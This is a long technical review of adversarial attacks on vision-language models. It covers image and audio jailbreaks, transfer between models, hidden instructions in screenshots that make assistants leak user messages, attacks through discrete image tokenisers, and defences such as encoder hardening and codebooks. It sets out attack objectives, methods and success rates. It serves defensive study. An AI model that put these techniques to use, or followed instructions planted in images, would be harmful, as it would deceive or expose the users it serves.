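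This also explains why the certificate covers a detector and not the chatbot. A filter can block a prompt because of a rare alarm, but a guarantee that 0.9% of a chatbot's replies will be safe is useless.

### Other guarantees for text

Some published guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies, assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with one that allows some attacks to survive. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it still depends on how the GCG and PAIR attacks behaved in tests, so it might not hold for a new kind of attack.

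Work in 2026 has mostly extended smoothing to new kinds of change to the input. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random tokens from the model's attention without deleting them, so the rest keep their positions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee for closed models, because the defender needs only their inputs and outputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certificate for text classifiers that covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together, and finds substitutions the hardest to certify.

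Another approach is to train a classifier so that each edited character can change its output only by a bounded amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes LipsLev, a 2024 method that does this for small text classifiers. If one edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 1, three edits cannot overturn a lead of 3.5.

### How far an image certificate reaches

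Certified radii for images also look small. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, lets each colour value shift by about three-quarters of a brightness level. On a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a shift of about five levels, compared with eight in the standard test.

Comparing the number of inputs inside each radius is fairer. Replacing up to two tokens in a 16-token request gives about 300 billion prompts. Shifting any 87,000 of an image's 150,528 values by one level stays within the image radius, and this alone gives more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ images. Smoothing covers far more images than prompts because a slightly altered image produces almost the same noisy copies as the original, whereas two prompts that differ in three tokens share only one masked copy in a thousand.

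## Continuous images fed into language models

An attacker can target the language model in a vision-language model with either text or pictures, so researchers can compare the two kinds of input directly on the same model. Pictures also let ordinary users carry out something close to an embedding-space attack, because the model converts each picture into vectors and processes them alongside the words.

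### From pixels to vectors

The open models in these experiments have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. It is usually a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A projection, which can be as simple as one matrix, converts the features into vectors as wide as the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes everything as one sequence:

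E(text before) ‖ P(g(x)) ‖ E(text after)

Here x is the picture, g is the encoder, P is the projection and E looks up token embeddings. The design is known as adapter-based, because the projection adapts an existing encoder to an existing language model. (Some other models turn pictures into discrete tokens instead.)

All three parts are differentiable. If h = P(g(x)) holds the picture's vectors, the chain rule gives

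∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ₕL

where J records how each number in h changes with each pixel value. An attacker with the weights can therefore run PGD on the pixels and never has to round anything to a token.

A picture acts as a soft prompt that anyone can upload, though an attacker can use only vectors that some picture produces. MiniGPT-4, an open model built on Vicuna, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 32 vectors. At a width of 5,120, those vectors hold 163,840 numbers, while the picture has only 150,528 values, so even an ideal encoder couldn't reach every combination, and real encoders probably reach far fewer. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tried to make pictures whose embeddings matched those of a written prompt, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

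### One language model, two ways in

Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on images to make the model produce a toxic phrase in a harmless conversation, the same kind of goal as in their text experiments. They started from random noise, set no real limit on how much the image could change, and stopped after 500 steps or at the first success.

| Model | Success | Mean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
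| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

The last column is the Euclidean length of the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the picture is 224 pixels square, a length of 0.86 spread evenly shifts each colour value by about 0.6 of a brightness level, and 3.91 shifts it by about 2.6. The starting picture was noise, so a small change had no practical use, but it shows how little the attack needed to alter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times as vulnerable as the others, although its figures give a ratio between 3 and 4.5.

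MiniGPT-4 contains an unmodified Vicuna chatbot. The best text attack in the same paper succeeded on Vicuna 8% of the time, compared with 100% for the image attack. This gap reflects a weak text attack as well as a strong image attack, since another text attack, GCG, did far better on Vicuna a month later.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a more even comparison. They looked for a single picture that would work with any harmful request, by making 66 derogatory sentences y₁ to y₆₆ more likely:

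minimise −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

The text version replaced the picture's 32 vectors in MiniGPT-4 with 32 tokens and minimised the same loss using AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor. Both searches ran for 5,000 iterations, but the text search took about 12 times as much computation. The table gives the share of harmful replies to 40 requests, with ten replies sampled per request and each checked by hand.

| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Changes up to 16/255 | Any picture | 32 tokens |
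|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The unrestricted picture outperformed the tokens in every row, and the picture with limited changes outperformed them in three. None of the 66 sentences concerned crime, so the picture seems to have made the model more likely to give harmful replies in general. But MiniGPT-4 was a weak target. Even without an attack, it gave harmful replies to about half the requests of some kinds. Qi and colleagues also say that a better text search might narrow the gap.

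Bailey and colleagues used that better search in attacks on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had more safety training. They compared adversarial images with 32-token text attacks found by GCG. The attacks aimed to make the model answer harmful requests, output one exact sentence whatever the user asked, or copy the user's message into a correctly formatted command that would email it to the attacker.

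| Attacker's input | Exact sentence | Leaked message | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Changes up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Changes up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Changes up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Any picture | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 32 GCG tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

For jailbreaks, GCG came within ten points of the best image attack. Images had a much larger advantage when the attacker needed precise control. This fits the earlier estimate that a short suffix carries enough information to overturn a refusal but not to determine much text. However, the 13.5% figure understates how close GCG came, because most replies contained the required sentence and then continued with other text.

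Allowing any image lowered the jailbreak rate from 92% to 64%. The more successful images were still allowed, so the search must have failed to find them. Bailey and colleagues think the search fitted the image so closely to the agreeing opening that the model produced the opening but never went on to answer. The near-total failure at 2/255 could also be due to the limits of this search.

### A picture that stands in for a sentence

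Bailey and colleagues also asked whether a picture could have the same effect as a written instruction. Since they couldn't match the instruction's vectors, they matched its effect on the output:

M(x, c) ≈ M(x₀, p ‖ c) for every user message c

M gives the model's output probabilities, p is the instruction, x₀ is an ordinary picture and x is the one the search adjusts. Their instruction was to treat the Eiffel Tower as having moved to Rome. They tested it with 20 questions whose answers should change as a result, such as which river runs beside the tower.

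The written instruction worked on all 20. An unrestricted picture worked on 85%, but a picture with changes of at most 16/255 worked on only 10%, though the same limit had been ample for the fixed sentence. Pictures are therefore not more effective than text at everything, since one English sentence was better than any picture the search found at installing a new belief that carries over to related questions.

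### Forty models and almost no transfer

A picture that jailbreaks one open model would be much more dangerous if it also worked on closed ones. The early evidence was mixed. Qi and colleagues made pictures on one of three models and found that they raised the share of toxic replies from the other two, for example from 34.2% to 57.5% in one case and from 9.2% to 17.9% in another. For each pair of models, though, they reported only the most successful of four pictures. Bailey and colleagues found no transfer for pictures meant to make a model produce an exact sentence. A picture optimised on two models together succeeded on them 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on a third.

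Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Most came from the Prismatic collection, on which Gupta and colleagues later got text suffixes to transfer. Each image had to make a model give answers that were both harmful and useful across many requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers.

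Optimized images jailbroke every model attacked, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But an image optimized against one model had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, after about as many steps as a single model needed, but failed on every model outside the group.

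They found some transfer only when the models were nearly identical. They started four models from the same encoder, language model and untrained projection, and gave three of them extra training data. An image made for the first model scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through the data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

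One change in training stopped transfer completely. Some developers train the projection alone before training it together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training). Images made for a one-stage model failed on its two-stage version, although both had begun with identical parts. Images made for a group of eight closely related models transferred almost completely to a held-out relative, but not to the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection matters most, which would explain why image jailbreaks transfer about as badly as soft prompts.

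Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images may give an attack too much freedom. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image has about 10^2,000,000 possible versions, compared with roughly 10^100 for a GCG suffix. A search over so many images can jailbreak eight models by exploiting a separate quirk of each, without finding a weakness they share. This would explain why attacking eight models together was as quick as attacking one. It remains a conjecture, and they stress that their failure to find transferable jailbreaks doesn't show that none exist.

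### Changing what a model sees

Within a year, another group reported success rates above 90% on closed commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which alters one picture so that a model describes a different one. It needs no access to the target model and uses no language model in the search. It repeatedly takes a random crop of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and makes the crop's embedding more similar to that of the target picture:

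maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop(x_target)) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255

Here f₁ to f_m are open image encoders, which in the main experiments are three versions of CLIP. Cropping is essential because the attack overfits to these encoders without it. When the attack compared whole images, it reached the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success on commercial models. The same kind of overfitting harms GCG suffixes.

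M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. An attack counted as a success if the model's descriptions of the altered and target pictures scored above 0.3 for similarity. This test is lenient, as GPT-4o's description contained all the keywords for the target picture only 13% of the time.

These results don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the attacks have different aims. Bailey and colleagues distinguish between changing the data in a picture and hiding instructions in it. Encoders trained by different companies all have to recognise dogs and bicycles, so an attacker who makes a picture look like a dog to three of them has a fair chance of fooling a fourth. Nothing in that training would make the encoders share a pattern that overrides a refusal. M-Attack's success rate also doesn't measure harm, since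 mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't break any rule the developer set for the model.

### Noisy gradients in pictures

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's gradients were very poor. Its encoders divide each picture into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop slightly changes what falls in every patch. Even when two crops shared most of their pixels, their gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, so continuous inputs evidently don't guarantee useful gradients.

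Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of different crops, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops and no correlation, this is a tenth of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 28%, and more crops could never bring it below 20%. The attack also aims at two pictures similar to the target, as well as the target itself, and uses a better choice of encoders. These are its results on commercial models from 2026, with a limit of 16/255:

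| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

Adding two more open models to the search raised success on the two GPT models to 73% and 75%. Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the judges differed. Reasoning doesn't seem to protect models much either. Responses from OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned suspicious marks in a picture but still described the false content.

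Success still depends on the size of the change. With a limit of 8/255, attacks on the GPT-6 models succeeded between 44% and 51% of the time, and with a limit of 4/255 they succeeded at most 20% of the time. The exact figures also vary between tests. For GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports 76% and 58% in two tests that seem to use the same settings.

Rival attacks are even harder to compare, because each group found that the other's attack barely worked while its own succeeded. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 26% on Claude 3.5, against 7% for M-Attack. When Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack on newer models, it succeeded at most 3% of the time on the three in the table. They had to replace some of its unreleased images with a fallback from the official code, which may have weakened the attack.

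### Jailbreak pictures for unseen models

An attacker might try to combine the two aims by making a harmless photograph look to the model like a page of written instructions. Current attacks are probably too imprecise for this. The instructions would have to come through almost word for word, and in the table M-Attack-V2 conveyed every keyword of an ordinary scene at most 48% of the time.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, instead tried to make refusal attacks transfer by removing some of the freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed. Their method, UltraBreak, places an adversarial pattern on a blank background at a random position, angle and size in every step, so only features that survive those changes help. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

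TV(x) = Σ √( (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² )

This favours smooth shapes over fine noise. Because these limits make the search harder, UltraBreak also relaxes the target. It averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and rewards similarity to a mixture of the target's current and later tokens rather than requiring an exact sequence. This relaxation of the output is continuous, so the attacker never has to round it.

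Cui and colleagues optimised one picture on a single open model and tested it on other open models and three commercial ones, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They report higher average success on unseen models than earlier gradient-based image attacks. This is the best evidence so far that image jailbreaks can transfer between models. But the three commercial models are small and no longer current. The requests used to optimise the picture also told the model to begin with an agreeing phrase, and such wording can have a considerable effect without any picture.

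UltraBreak's constraints push the pattern towards recognisable letters and shapes. Bailey and colleagues also saw readable text and objects appear when they trained patches to work anywhere in a picture. M-Attack transfers by adding details of a real target scene. In all three cases, an attack that has to keep working despite changes looks less like noise and more like a picture of something, much as fluent jailbreaks tend to transfer better than gibberish.

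An attacker can also skip the search and write the request in the picture. FigStep, an attack that Cui and colleagues use for comparison, shows the model an image of an unfinished list and asks it to fill in the items. The attack needs no gradients and can be used on any model that can read text in images, but the attacker must make a new picture for each request. FigStep depends little on pixels being continuous, because it delivers ordinary language through a channel where safety training may be weaker.

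### Assistants that read screens

The attacker is often someone other than the user. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that looks at screenshots, reads email and acts for its user, while an attacker controls one image on a web page. They trained square patches of pixels and left the rest of the image unchanged. A patch covering 7% of the image in a fixed position made LLaVA output the exact target sentence 95% of the time, but made it leak the user's message only 4% of the time. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, about a fifth of the image, raised the leak rate to 92%.

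Real attackers may not know where their image will appear on the screen. When the patch could be anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the picture to produce the sentence reliably, and even then it never made the model leak the message. But these movable patches still worked well after added noise and heavy JPEG compression, although Bailey and colleagues hadn't trained them for this.

These attacks used the model's own weights. The results on transfer suggest that hidden commands would usually fail against a closed assistant, unless the company had built it from an open model with very few changes. Misleading the assistant about what is on the screen looks more practical. An assistant that mistakes one product for another may buy the wrong one, and it would have no reason to refuse. This is an inference from M-Attack-V2's results on photographs, since its experiments didn't include agents or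 screenshots. The attacker could also write legible instructions in the image, which requires no knowledge of the model.

### Cleaning the picture or hardening the encoder

Qi and colleagues tested a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then restores it with an image-generating model. MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies 34.8% of the time when shown an ordinary picture. A picture altered by up to 64/255 raised this to 67.2%, and DiffPure lowered it to between 30% and 39%, depending on the amount of noise. DiffPure was less effective on a subtler picture altered by up to 16/255, reducing the rate from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%. The pictures weren't designed to defeat DiffPure, and Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack, such as one using BPDA, might get past it.

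Qi and colleagues consider adversarial training too expensive for large language models, and note that most such defences assume a fixed set of labels. A developer could avoid both problems by training only the encoder, so that a slightly altered picture gives almost the same vectors as the original encoder g₀ gives for the unaltered one:

min over g of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖² ]

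The encoder is usually much smaller than the language model, and this loss needs no labels. But it doesn't protect against images that aren't small alterations of other images, such as a visible patch or a page of text. Defenses against small changes have also improved slowly. Bailey and colleagues point out that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by only 4.81 percentage points between October 2020 and August 2023, and it has risen by about three more since.

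### Audio

A model that accepts sound through an encoder and a projection is open to the same kind of attack. One second of speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample holds 256,000 bits, so five seconds hold more than a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to bring new weaknesses, and Qi and colleagues conjectured that attacks like theirs would work on it. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, that extends hidden instructions to sound. An attacker who uploads a file controls every sample, but playing the sound in a room is harder because the attack has to survive echoes and background noise, much as a movable patch has to work anywhere on the screen. An attacker can also speak the instruction aloud, which is the audio equivalent of writing it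 in a picture.

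## Images turned into discrete tokens

Most vision-language models pass a picture to the language model as continuous vectors. Others first convert it into tokens from a finite list, so that pictures arrive in the same form as text. An attacker can make tiny changes to the pixels, but a change affects the language model only if it alters at least one token. Studying these models therefore comes close to isolating the effect of discreteness from other differences between pictures and text.

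### From a picture to a list of codes

The conversion is called vector quantisation. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the design on which later image tokenisers build. In a vision-language model it has three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the picture into vectors h₁ to h_T, often one for each small region.
2. The tokeniser compares each vector with a learned codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K, and records the index of the nearest: qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖.
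3. The language model receives an embedding for each index, much as it does for a text token.

Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta, turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). Each token holds 13 bits, so the image shrinks about 470-fold, from about 6.3 million bits to 13,312. An attacker still has up to 40 times as many bits to work with as in a 20-token text suffix.

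The gradient breaks in the second step. All the vectors that are nearest to the same codebook entry get the same index, so the codebook divides the space into cells, and moving a vector within its cell changes nothing. If x is the picture, h an encoder vector and z the codebook entry that replaces it, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h · ∂h/∂x

The middle factor is zero inside a cell and undefined on its boundary, so ordinary PGD receives no signal.

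Developers face the same problem when they train the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues solved it by copying the gradient at z to h unchanged, as if the middle factor were 1. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.48, which rounds to 0. If raising the value from 0 would lower the loss, gradient descent with the copied gradient raises the encoder's output, and an increase of 0.03 is enough to switch the token.

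This is called straight-through estimation, the simplest form of BPDA, which is the technique that broke thermometer encoding. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective. Training usually also includes a penalty that keeps each vector close to its codebook entry, and *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains that this makes the estimate more accurate. The developer therefore already has a substitute for the missing gradient and has trained the encoder so that the substitute works.

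### A shortcut around Chameleon's tokeniser

On Chameleon, an attacker can't copy the gradient directly from the language model's embeddings to the image encoder's vectors, because the embeddings have 4,096 numbers and the vectors have 256. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, called a tokeniser shortcut, to connect the two. One version, the embedding shortcut, maps each encoder vector to an approximate token embedding. The other, the one-hot shortcut, is a continuous relaxation: it predicts a probability for every token and gives the language model the average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities.

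They then ran 500 signed gradient steps on the pixels, with no limit on how much the picture could change. The target was a reply that began by agreeing to the request and restating it. GCG optimized a 20-token suffix toward the same target. The table gives success rates on 80 harmful requests to Chameleon-7B, with a separate picture or suffix for each request.

| Attack | With the shortcut in place | With the real tokeniser |
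|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG suffix | – | 63.8% |

Their highest success rate, 72.5%, came from a single image optimised on 10 other requests using the embedding shortcut. GCG's best shared suffix reached 50.0%.

Rando and colleagues conclude that pictures outperform text, but this is true only in the middle column, where the language model received the shortcut's continuous output instead of image tokens. Those results are really embedding-space attacks, limited to vectors that some picture can produce. An attacker who can only upload a picture has to use the real tokeniser, and GCG did better in that setting. The 72.5% also appears to come from a test with the shortcut in place. It would probably be much lower without it, since none of the individual pictures made with the embedding shortcut worked with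 the real tokeniser.

With thermometer encoding, too, an approximation worked much better on the backward pass alone than on both the forward and backward passes. Rando and colleagues seem to have used their shortcuts on both passes, so 47.5% is probably well below what a better search would achieve.

Like GBDA, the one-hot shortcut was sensitive to temperature. At a temperature of 1, the predictions were so confident that the gradient nearly vanished, and the attack succeeded 12.9% of the time with the shortcut. At 10, the mixtures were presumably too unlike real tokens, and the attack succeeded 25.6% of the time. Without the shortcut, it never succeeded at either temperature. The results in the table are for a temperature of 6.

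### Computation, transfer and a defence trained on text

Successful adversarial images and GCG suffixes each took about 100 steps to optimize. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 tokens for an image, and 512 forward passes over 20 tokens for GCG. Rando and colleagues count a backward pass as three forward passes, which gives 400,000 units of computation for an image and 1,060,000 for a suffix. An image therefore takes a little over a third of the computation, even though the attacker adjusts about 50 times as many tokens.

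That comparison also assumes the shortcut. With the real tokeniser, only about two thirds as many one-hot pictures worked, which raises the computation to roughly 600,000 units per working picture. This is still less than GCG needs, so pictures kept their advantage in computation even when turned into discrete tokens.

The pictures didn't transfer to other models. On Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, they never succeeded. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the requests alone and 41.3% for the best GCG suffix. The failure of the embedding-shortcut pictures is weak evidence about transfer, because the ones made for single requests also failed on Chameleon-7B once the real tokeniser was restored. The one-hot pictures are better evidence, but Chameleon-30B was hard to attack, and even GCG succeeded there at most 6.3% of the time.

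Rando and colleagues also attacked a version of Chameleon-7B with circuit breakers trained only on text. The defence worked at least as well against images as against text. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to zero for the one-hot shortcut, from 70.0% to 3.8% for the embedding shortcut, and from 63.8% to 10.0% for GCG. A plausible reason is that circuit breakers act on the harmful reply, which is text even when the input is an image. But these attacks all tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and text attacks with other targets had already beaten the defence.

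A perplexity filter would be less useful against the adversarial images than against GCG, which raised the average perplexity of the prompt's tokens. The adversarial images had lower perplexity than ordinary images.

### Changing the tokens without knowing the task

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, limited the attacker to changes too small to notice easily, and ran the real tokeniser on every forward pass. One of their attacks needs only the encoder. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from where they were:

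maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

They call this attack unsupervised because it uses no labels. It also doesn't use the codebook or the language model, so the same altered picture can disrupt any system that relies on the tokeniser. They compared it with end-to-end attacks, which require knowledge of the task and use straight-through estimation to pass gradients from the final answer back to the pixels.

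The table shows accuracy for UniTok, a tokeniser that can also classify pictures by itself. The last two rows are for a vision-language model that combines UniTok with Llama 2 7B to answer questions about pictures.

| Test | No attack | Unsupervised, 2/255 | Unsupervised, 4/255 | End-to-end, 2/255 | End-to-end, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
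| Caltech101 labels | 85.7% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VQAv2 questions | 73.2% | 43.9% | 38.1% | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| OK-VQA questions | 59.6% | 27.5% | 24.9% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Changing pixels by two brightness levels was enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though every picture went through the codebook. The unsupervised attack reduced accuracy less on question answering, partly because a model can guess some answers without a usable picture. The model still answered 30.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly when the perturbation bound was 16/255.

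Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made the model describe a train at a station as a panda in a zoo by moving the picture's vectors towards those of a target picture. When they used the language model's gradients as well, they made it caption a photograph of a pedestrian with a request to transfer money to an account. These attacks stayed within 4/255. The paper shows only a few captions and gives no success rate, but these examples show that an attacker can sometimes make a model output an exact sentence even when a real tokeniser processes the image.

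### Fine-tuning the tokeniser alone

Bhagwatkar and colleagues hardened the encoder by training it to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors as the original, as described earlier for continuous image inputs. They trained for one pass through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per picture, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. The codebook makes the defence somewhat easier, because the new vectors only have to land in the same cells as the old ones rather than match them exactly.

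The table shows average accuracy before and after fine-tuning with ε = 8/255, under end-to-end attacks. FuseLIP, a model for matching pictures and text, uses a different tokeniser, TiTok.

| System | Tokeniser | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, four tests | Original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| | Fine-tuned | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok classifier, three tests | Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
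| | Fine-tuned | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| UniTok with Llama 2, three tests | Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

These gains are large for a method that leaves the language model unchanged, though ordinary accuracy fell by between five and eight points. Training with ε = 16/255 lowered accuracy further and added little or no robustness. In one timing test, fine-tuning the tokeniser took 1.17 seconds per example, compared with 2.56 for adversarial training of a whole system. Whole-system training gave the best robustness on the task used in training, but it generalised badly. When the resulting tokeniser was put back into FuseLIP, accuracy on a retrieval task was 15.2%, compared with 60.4% for the tokeniser-only method.

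The unsupervised attack makes the fine-tuned tokenisers look more robust than they are. TiTok turns each picture into 128 tokens, and after fine-tuning at 8/255 the attack changed none of them, even at 4/255. Yet an end-to-end attack at 4/255 cut FuseLIP's accuracy on an easy ten-class test from 89.6% to 48.8%. FuseLIP receives only a picture's tokens, so the end-to-end attack must have changed some of them, which the unsupervised attack was too weak to do.

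### A codebook added as a defence

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, added codebooks to a model similar to LLaVA-1.5 to stop gradient attacks. A jailbreak that could change the image without limit succeeded on 73.8% of requests to LLaVA-1.5 and on none to the new model. They credit the codebooks with blocking the gradient that the attacker needs.

This looks very much like gradient masking. The attack's loss stopped falling after about 250 steps, and smaller step sizes did even worse because they rarely moved a vector into another cell. Q-MLLM's own training passes an approximate gradient through the codebook, but Zhao and colleagues report no attack that does the same. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the model withstands searches that don't use gradients.

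Other results in the paper show that some pictures could still get harmful answers from the model. FigStep, which writes a request inside a picture, succeeded 3.4% of the time, although the model refused all the FigStep prompts when they came without a picture. An attacker with no limit on the changes could submit pictures like these. The tests used different requests, but if a search over all possible pictures finds nothing when a simple picture of text sometimes works, the search is probably poor.

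### Why an image code is not like a word

A language model receives both image codes and words as entries from a finite list, but an attacker has to change them in very different ways. An image tokeniser is differentiable up to its last step, so an attacker can use the gradient to find which pixels will move a vector towards another code's cell, and thousands of tiny changes can together carry it across the boundary. A text tokeniser takes characters, so the smallest possible change is one character, which a reader can see.

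Neighbouring codes also tend to be closer in meaning than neighbouring words. At 2/255, attacks that failed to change the larger FuseLIP model's answer still changed 118 of the 128 tokens on average. A sentence with that many tokens replaced would hardly keep its meaning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that changing tokens isn't enough for a successful attack, so they aim to move the vectors as far as possible.

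An image attacker has less freedom than GCG in one respect, because it has to find a picture that the encoder turns into the desired codes, whereas GCG can put any token in any position.

An attack fails if every vector stays in its quantisation cell, so quantisation must make some pictures safe. But so many tokens change at 2/255 that few pictures can be safe this way. On Chameleon, quantisation disabled every picture made with the embedding shortcut, but pictures made with the one-hot shortcut worked for 38 of the 80 requests. UniTok's codebook gave no useful protection against small changes once the attacker substituted a gradient for the missing one, which takes hardly any extra computation.

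It's less clear how much quantisation hinders jailbreaks. The 47.5% success rate on Chameleon is lower than the 100% that Carlini and colleagues achieved on models with continuous image inputs, but the models and goals differed and the search on Chameleon was flawed. A fairer test would run a straight-through attack on Q-MLLM and on the same model without its codebooks.

### What current models use

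Rando and colleagues expected more models like Chameleon to appear within months. Two years later, most open models still use continuous inputs. *Kelix Technical Report* (February 2026) notes that most vision-language models still combine discrete text tokens with continuous image features. *MANZANO* (2025) describes a model that uses continuous vectors for the pictures it reads and discrete tokens for the pictures it generates, because discrete inputs did worse on tasks such as reading documents. Models without a separate encoder can also take continuous inputs. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified projects patches of pixels directly into the language model, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). Developers of the leading closed models publish little about how their models work.

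Discrete inputs are catching up with continuous ones, however. The Chinese company Meituan released *LongCat-Next* (2026), an open model with 68.5 billion parameters that converts pictures and sound into tokens. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a discrete model competitive with Qwen3-VL, a strong continuous one. *G-STAR* (November 2026) reports average scores of 64.7 for discrete inputs and 64.6 for continuous ones in a small model.

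Much of this improvement came from giving each patch of the picture more bits. With L codebooks of C entries each, a patch holds L · log₂C bits. In one comparison by Zou and colleagues, going from one codebook of 16,384 entries to eight raised the number of bits per patch from 14 to 112 and the average score from 51.2 to 64.0. The score on a test of reading text in pictures rose from 367 to 652 out of 1,000. The extra bits also give an attacker more to control, so tokenisers good enough to replace continuous inputs will probably restrict attackers less than Chameleon's does.
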